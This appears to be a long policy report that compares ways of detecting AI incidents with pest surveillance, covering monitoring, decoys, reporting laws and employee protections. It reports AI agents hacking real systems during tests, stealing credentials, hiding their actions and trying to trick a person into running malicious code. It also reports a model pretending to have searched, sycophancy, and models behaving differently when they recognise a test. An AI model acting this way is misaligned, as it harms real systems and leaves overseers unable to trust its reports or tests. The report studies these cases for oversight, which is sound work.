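One defence outside the two companies partly worked. Claude had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to look for malware. Claude stole the company's credentials through the scanner, which Anthropic believes treated PyPI packages as safe to install. Removing the package limited the damage but did not alert Anthropic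 that its test had reached the internet.

Anthropic found three incidents in two days that it had missed for months, because it had kept the records and now knew what to look for. Researchers in Milwaukee had likewise returned to stored water samples to answer a new question. A search of this kind will usually miss problems it isn't designed to find. Anthropic does not estimate its review's sensitivity, so three is a minimum for the runs it covered.

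According to Axios, Meta also disclosed after the Hugging Face breach that its models had hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures came close together partly because searching had increased. At least one of Anthropic's incidents happened before the Hugging Face breach but would have become public only afterwards.

### Outside testers and outside reports

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests of leading models. In August 2026, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* reported that agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that these actions included an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. Outside testers can look for problems that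 a developer has not considered, and can report what they find without relying on the developer.

Outside researchers have less independence when they investigate an incident inside a company, because the company holds the records. OpenAI brought in the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites reporting and research suggesting that the company may have limited this audit, and that the agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. The letter is a request for answers and doesn't establish either point. A month earlier, Representative Casar's office (2026) had published a congressional letter criticising OpenAI for not releasing the relevant logs.

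Misuse can also be discovered through a tip. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Within days, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had gained access through a contractor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). In its statement, Anthropic mentioned a report of the access but no alert from its own monitoring. Limiting a release to a few partners leaves the developer fewer users to watch, but some of the activity may then take place on systems it can't see directly.

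### Incident databases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that gathers cases from news coverage. The independent AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public. Such databases can show that the same fault has occurred in several products, but someone must notice and publicise each case before it can be added.

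They therefore have much the same bias as counts of first detections of pests. A chatbot that insults its users will probably appear in the news, but a model that quietly makes worse loan decisions may not. Anthropic's three incidents could not have appeared in a public database before the company disclosed them.

For the same reason, the cases above can't show what share of AI problems each route finds. An estimate like the American one for plant pests would require a large set of incidents with a record of who noticed each one first. It would also need rules for mixed cases such as the GPT-4o fault, which could count as a find by expert testers, users or the developer's monitoring.

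### Reporting duties in the European Union and California

The European Union and California both require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the government. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets the EU requirement, and the deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). California's requirement comes from the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53.

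| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations |
| What they must report | Serious incidents | "Critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
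| Deadline | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days after discovery |
| Urgent cases | Covered by the shorter deadlines | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Can the public report? | Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act | Yes, through an online portal |

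The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm BCLP summarises the two deadlines in the table. The code of practice is voluntary, so providers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) describes a separate duty under Article 73 to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems.

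ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that, under the code, developers must report serious disruption when they reasonably suspect that a model caused it, even if they aren't certain. But the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives companies some discretion.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It covers four kinds of incident:

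- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- death or injury because the developer has lost control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

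The GPT-4o update does not seem to fit any of these. Anthropic's incidents don't seem to either, based on its own account, since nobody was hurt and the company saw no deliberate attempt to escape. The Hugging Face case comes closest to the fourth kind because the agents tried to hide what they were doing. But the law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so lawyers could disagree about whether the exclusion applies.

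SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for reporting than New Zealand does for unfamiliar organisms. Three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident require harm to have occurred already. A low threshold produces thousands of mistaken reports, but it can also catch a problem before it does harm.

The deadlines also don't shorten the time before discovery. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but a 15-day deadline for reporting them would have started only in late July. Pluess and colleagues' measure of reaction time had the same limitation when a pest's arrival date was unknown. A developer that rarely searches its records will have few incidents to report and can still meet every deadline.

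The EU guidance partly addresses this. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that signs of a coming incident are often scattered and easily lost before a provider learns of it. The Commission therefore considers it essential for providers to track and document relevant information in advance. It also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to stay silent.

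In California, developers and members of the public submit reports through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state must review developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public. Members of the public are also unlikely to see a company's internal tests, so they will mostly report problems with released products.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the annual reports will be anonymised and that a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

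### Employees and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can see internal tests and ignored warnings that no user or journalist would know about. Like growers who find a quarantine pest, they are well placed to recognise a serious problem but may lose a great deal by reporting it.

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

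The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the organisation OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

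Outsiders can't tell from the public statements which account is right, because OpenAI has not specified what information it says the researchers mishandled. Sharing it could have been a serious breach or a normal part of working with an auditor. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues who don't know what they are allowed to share may share less. Neither side has provided evidence on whether employees have become less willing to raise concerns.

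SB 53 offers some protection to employees who report problems. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, and no developer covered by the law may punish a protected employee for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not to outside evaluators such as METR.

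## What early detection of AI problems would need

Anthropic found its three incidents only because another company's disclosure prompted it to search old test runs. With planned surveillance, such searches would be routine, like port surveys for pests. The table pairs each method of finding pests with a counterpart for finding AI problems.

| Method for pests | Counterpart for AI | Already in use | Proposed |
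|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sampling | Privacy-preserving samples of conversation logs | Inside Anthropic | Audits that outsiders can repeat on public data |
| Lure traps | Detectors for known faults | Developers' safety classifiers | Detectors that read only the model's replies |
| Sentinel plants and hives | Decoys | Decoy servers for AI hacking agents | Decoy accounts that pose as ordinary users |
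| Port surveys | Checks where models enter use | Simulated deployments at OpenAI | Checks at sites that host models for download |
| Public reports | An open channel with triage | Separate channels for different developers and databases | One shared form, and a duty to answer |

These pairings are an analogy with pest surveillance, not an established framework. Decoy accounts, checks at hosting sites and the duty to answer are suggestions from the analogy. Published research describes the other entries.

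### Sampling conversation logs

Logs are the closest equivalent to DNA in water, because they record a model's output whether or not anyone noticed a problem. But they also contain users' private information, so a developer can't simply hand them to outside inspectors. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) audited 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from four countries and found personal health data in 21% of them.

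*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies its logs without having staff read them. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

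Like metabarcoding, Clio can reveal things nobody was looking for. It exposed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, even though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

The privacy filter also hides rare events, much as the Oregon eDNA survey discarded its smallest read counts. Anthropic turns this filter off for safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it detects patterns across many conversations.

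### The arithmetic of rare faults

If a fault occurs in one conversation out of 10 million, the rule of three implies that a developer needs a random sample of about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. A sample of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

Such a fault can still affect many people. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed models process billions of queries a day. A service with a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 cases of this fault daily.

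Processing the sample is fairly cheap. Clio cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about $14,600 for 30 million. Checking the alarms is harder. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations would raise about 30,000 false alarms for about three true cases. Britain received about that many hornet reports in 2024, and the alarms would take as long to check. If the detector also missed half of the true cases, the developer would need twice as many conversations and get twice as many false alarms.

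A second, independent check that dismissed 99% of the false alarms would leave about 300. But two similar detectors may both flag the same harmless text, just as carp DNA in a drain can cause repeated positives. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, often flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons.

Risk-weighted sampling can reduce the work much further. The developer samples more heavily from the conversations where a fault seems most likely, such as those where an agent can access other computers. The table assumes that this high-risk group makes up 1% of all conversations. Each sample has a 95% chance of including at least one true case of the fault and contains about three on average.

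| Where the developer samples | Fault rate there | Conversations needed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, at random | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30,000 |
| High-risk group with 80% of the cases | 1 in 125,000 | 375,000 | 375 |
| High-risk group with 10% of the cases | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3,000 |
| High-risk group with 1% of the cases | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30,000 |

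The gain from sampling a high-risk group depends on knowing where the fault is likely to be, because the sample will miss any cases outside that group. New Zealand's divers had the same problem with *Caulerpa*, which first turned up outside the ports they surveyed. A developer should therefore choose part of its sample at random.

It also has to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates how common a fault is. In the second row, three cases in 375,000 conversations would make the fault look 80 times as common as it is. Multiplying by the group's 1% share of traffic gives 0.08 cases per million conversations, close to the true figure of 0.1. The remaining difference comes from the 20% of cases outside the group. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) suggests this kind of sampling as a future improvement to OpenAI's own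 checks.

Developers can also forecast rare faults from smaller tests. A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, so a single trial would probably make the request look safe. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

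That is accurate enough to warn of some problems that a small test would miss. However, the method relies on test queries resembling the ones people will send after release, and a forecast based on ten queries can change considerably depending on which queries are chosen.

*PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour so that it can be studied before a model is released. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples the model until the behaviour occurs and then trains a copy on those examples. For a one-in-10-million fault, collecting the first examples would take a lot of computation.

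### Detectors and decoys

The main weakness of a lure trap is that somebody must choose the target beforehand, and a detector for a known fault has the same weakness. It can also miss part of its target. Anthropic's existing classifiers had flagged only 31% of one group of worrying role-play conversations that Clio identified.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes detectors for signs of psychological risk that read only the AI's replies. Developers can test them on invented conversations and outside datasets, so staff don't have to read users' chats routinely. But the detectors' probability estimates may not hold for real traffic. A developer that relied on those estimates could misjudge the detectors' sensitivity, like an agency that measures a trap's performance in a dense population and assumes it will perform as well when a species has just arrived.

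People also catch problems that automated monitoring misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share could be quite different for harmful behaviour by a model.

People already run decoy servers to detect AI agents that attack computers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes an early example. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), some decoys contain hidden instructions that trick an attacking agent into revealing itself or sabotaging its own work. Developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, which makes them safer for ordinary users but weakens this kind of decoy.

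Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. One attacking agent correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed clues to look for, and 19% when they did not. If a decoy records no attacks, attackers may simply have recognised it.

Decoy accounts could apply the same idea to chatbots. A scripted account might pose as a teenager asking about diets, hold the same conversations every week and record how the answers change. A hundred accounts each holding ten conversations a day would take about 82 years to reach 30 million, so they could not reliably find a one-in-10-million fault. They would be much better at detecting a change that affects everyone, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, or one that affects a particular group of users.

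### Checks at new releases

A new model's release is like a ship's arrival in port, because the developer knows when and where to look. Williams and colleagues describe a way to estimate how a model will behave after release. They take conversations from users who have allowed this use of their data, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply, and automatic graders check it for faults.

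The method works best when behaviour changes substantially. Across recent OpenAI releases, it correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming each fault would stay as common as before.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. A later test showed that the simulation would have revealed this before release. But the simulation underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do it, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering could reduce.

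For new kinds of misbehaviour, the team set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or one conversation in 33,000. A fault that appears in one conversation in 10 million is about 300 times rarer than that. Old conversations also can't reveal every fault that comes with a new ability, such as access to a tool that earlier models lacked.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for those based on recent private data. This is a fairly small loss of accuracy for a check that does not need the developer's cooperation, though the comparison covered only OpenAI's models and ordinary chat.

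AI problems can also arrive through sites that host models for download. Much as surveyors check around container depots, these sites could test new uploads and modified copies of existing models, starting with those spreading fastest. The tests would need updating as people found new faults, and a clean result would be little evidence of what users might do with a model after modifying it.

### An open channel for reports

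Many people already report strange AI behaviour by posting about it, much as hobbyists upload photographs of unfamiliar insects. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched the social network X for shared conversations and screenshots in which an AI system seemed to deceive its user or pursue a goal of its own, and used language models for most of the sorting.

| Stage, October 2025 to March 2026 | Number |
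|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick first check | 183,420 |
| Posts with clear evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

That is one incident for every 4,900 posts, so searching by hand would have been impractical. In a test on 52 posts, the model that assessed the evidence agreed with two human reviewers' joint scores about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. It could still mistake a convincing fake screenshot for a real one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be inaccurate, but a sudden increase in reports may justify an investigation.

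Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first check rose by only 70%. More talk about misbehaving AI therefore doesn't explain the whole increase, but more people using agents might. Later figures don't show a steady rise. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project with British government funding, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. June's count was therefore only about half that of the study's last month, though the two counts may not be comparable.

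Someone who wants to report a fault directly must first find the right place. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Many AI researchers did not know that some of these systems existed. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and classified problems in incompatible ways. The same fault can affect several companies' models, but the person who finds it usually has to notify each company separately.

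Longpre and colleagues built a single form for reporting AI faults, with six required fields. Early questions cover whether the fault has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it, and the answers determine which questions follow. The form can send a report to several developers, agencies and databases at once. A demonstration version exists, but the team has not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

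According to CounselStack's copy of the law, a report to California's official channel must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. But Longpre and colleagues found that developers also need to know the model's version and how the person accessed it. A member of the public may also struggle to explain why an incident meets the legal definition.

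A good form is of little use if nobody reads the reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that no existing mechanism committed governments or companies to respond to the broader kinds of incident that independent databases accept. A duty to answer could require the recipient to acknowledge each report within a few days and later give a decision with a brief reason, but it need not require a full investigation. New Zealand's pest specialists dismissed 84% of the calls that reached them and still found many new organisms among the rest.

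### Lessons from aviation, medicine and public health

Aviation has long collected reports of near misses, which are errors that did not cause an accident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the confidential safety reporting system that NASA runs for the American aviation regulator. American aviation reporting also offers limited immunity from penalties to encourage reporting. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI. The European Union's definition of a serious incident mostly requires actual harm, and New York has adopted California's narrow definition.

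Companies may fear that a report will become evidence against them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that fear of liability leads firms to hide investigation findings, and says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. It proposes making voluntary reports easy and anonymous. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal to separate reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act and to create independent investigators, as in aviation.

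European aviation law provides some evidence that a duty to report can work alongside such protection. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that the law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with fair treatment of the people who report, and requires identifying details to be removed. Anonymity would be harder in AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a technical description could reveal which one was involved. Protection also shouldn't excuse the harm itself, so a law could stop courts from using the report as evidence but still allow victims to sue.

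Collecting detailed reports similarly conflicts with protecting privacy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing free text with broad categories, each containing enough reports to hide individual cases. Investigators and courts could see more than the public. But an unfamiliar fault may not fit any category, so investigators would need to read the original conversation in at least some cases.

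Broader reporting rules would also create more work. Sidhu and colleagues warn that reports of every minor incident could burden both companies and authorities, especially if staff must read them all. Supporters of broader rules reply that small harms can add up to a serious one. AI could increase the burden. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use it to distract regulators with convincing false reports. Automatic sorting would help, as it does with hornet photographs, provided that people regularly check a random sample of the rejected reports.

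Public health agencies have experience interpreting incomplete reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used data on self-driving cars to test how well news-based records reflect reality. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision and the total distance driven. Monthly counts in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news coverage, were almost uncorrelated with the official collision counts (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

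Distance matters because more driving produces more collisions even if cars become safer. The equivalent for chatbots would be the number of conversations, and for agents perhaps the number of hours worked. Developers hold these figures, so a reporting law could require them alongside the incidents. Without them, we can't tell from the rise in incidents on X whether AI systems are becoming more likely to misbehave.

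### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a carp, which sheds DNA whether or not anyone is sampling the water, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it treats the situation as a simulation in which its actions do no harm.

Many tests are easy for language models to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six other models also distinguish tests from real conversations internally.

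However, a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models differed by more than one percentage point in how often they complied with requests. It also cites evidence that models usually behave much the same when they mention being tested. The risk is greatest for deliberate deception, where a small average difference could hide the most important case. Sampling real conversations largely avoids this problem, which is a good reason to continue monitoring after release.

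A faulty update can also reach all of an AI service's users within days, whereas a pest usually starts in one place. Developers can recreate that early stage by releasing an update gradually. If 1% of a service with a billion daily conversations received the update first, a one-in-10-million fault would occur about once a day. Over three days, it would have a 95% chance of occurring at least once, although the developer would still have to recognise it.

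AI problems are hard to recognize because researchers have no equivalent of a DNA reference library. A taxonomist can compare an unfamiliar mussel with known species, but AI researchers don't agree on what counts as one fault. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether the same failure in many deployments is one incident or many. The AI Incident Database offers several classification systems, but its editors have not applied any of them to every case.

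Other differences make AI problems easier to find and fix. A developer that kept its old logs can search them as soon as it learns of a new fault. Anthropic has agreed to retain no data from some business customers, so it cannot search their conversations this way. Developers can also give a model the same input thousands of times to see how often a fault recurs, which biologists cannot do with an invasion.

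A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it everywhere, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, but nobody can recall software that people have already downloaded. Abraham and colleagues contrast Uber's self-driving cars, which the company took off the road after a fatal crash in 2018, with deepfake tools, which users had copied thousands of times before any authority could act. They found that the risk from deepfakes fell after TikTok introduced a policy against them in August 2020, but not after broader government initiatives from 2022 to 2024. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the tools were much more widely available by then, but it suggests that checks at hosting sites would be most useful in the first days after an upload, before many people have copies.
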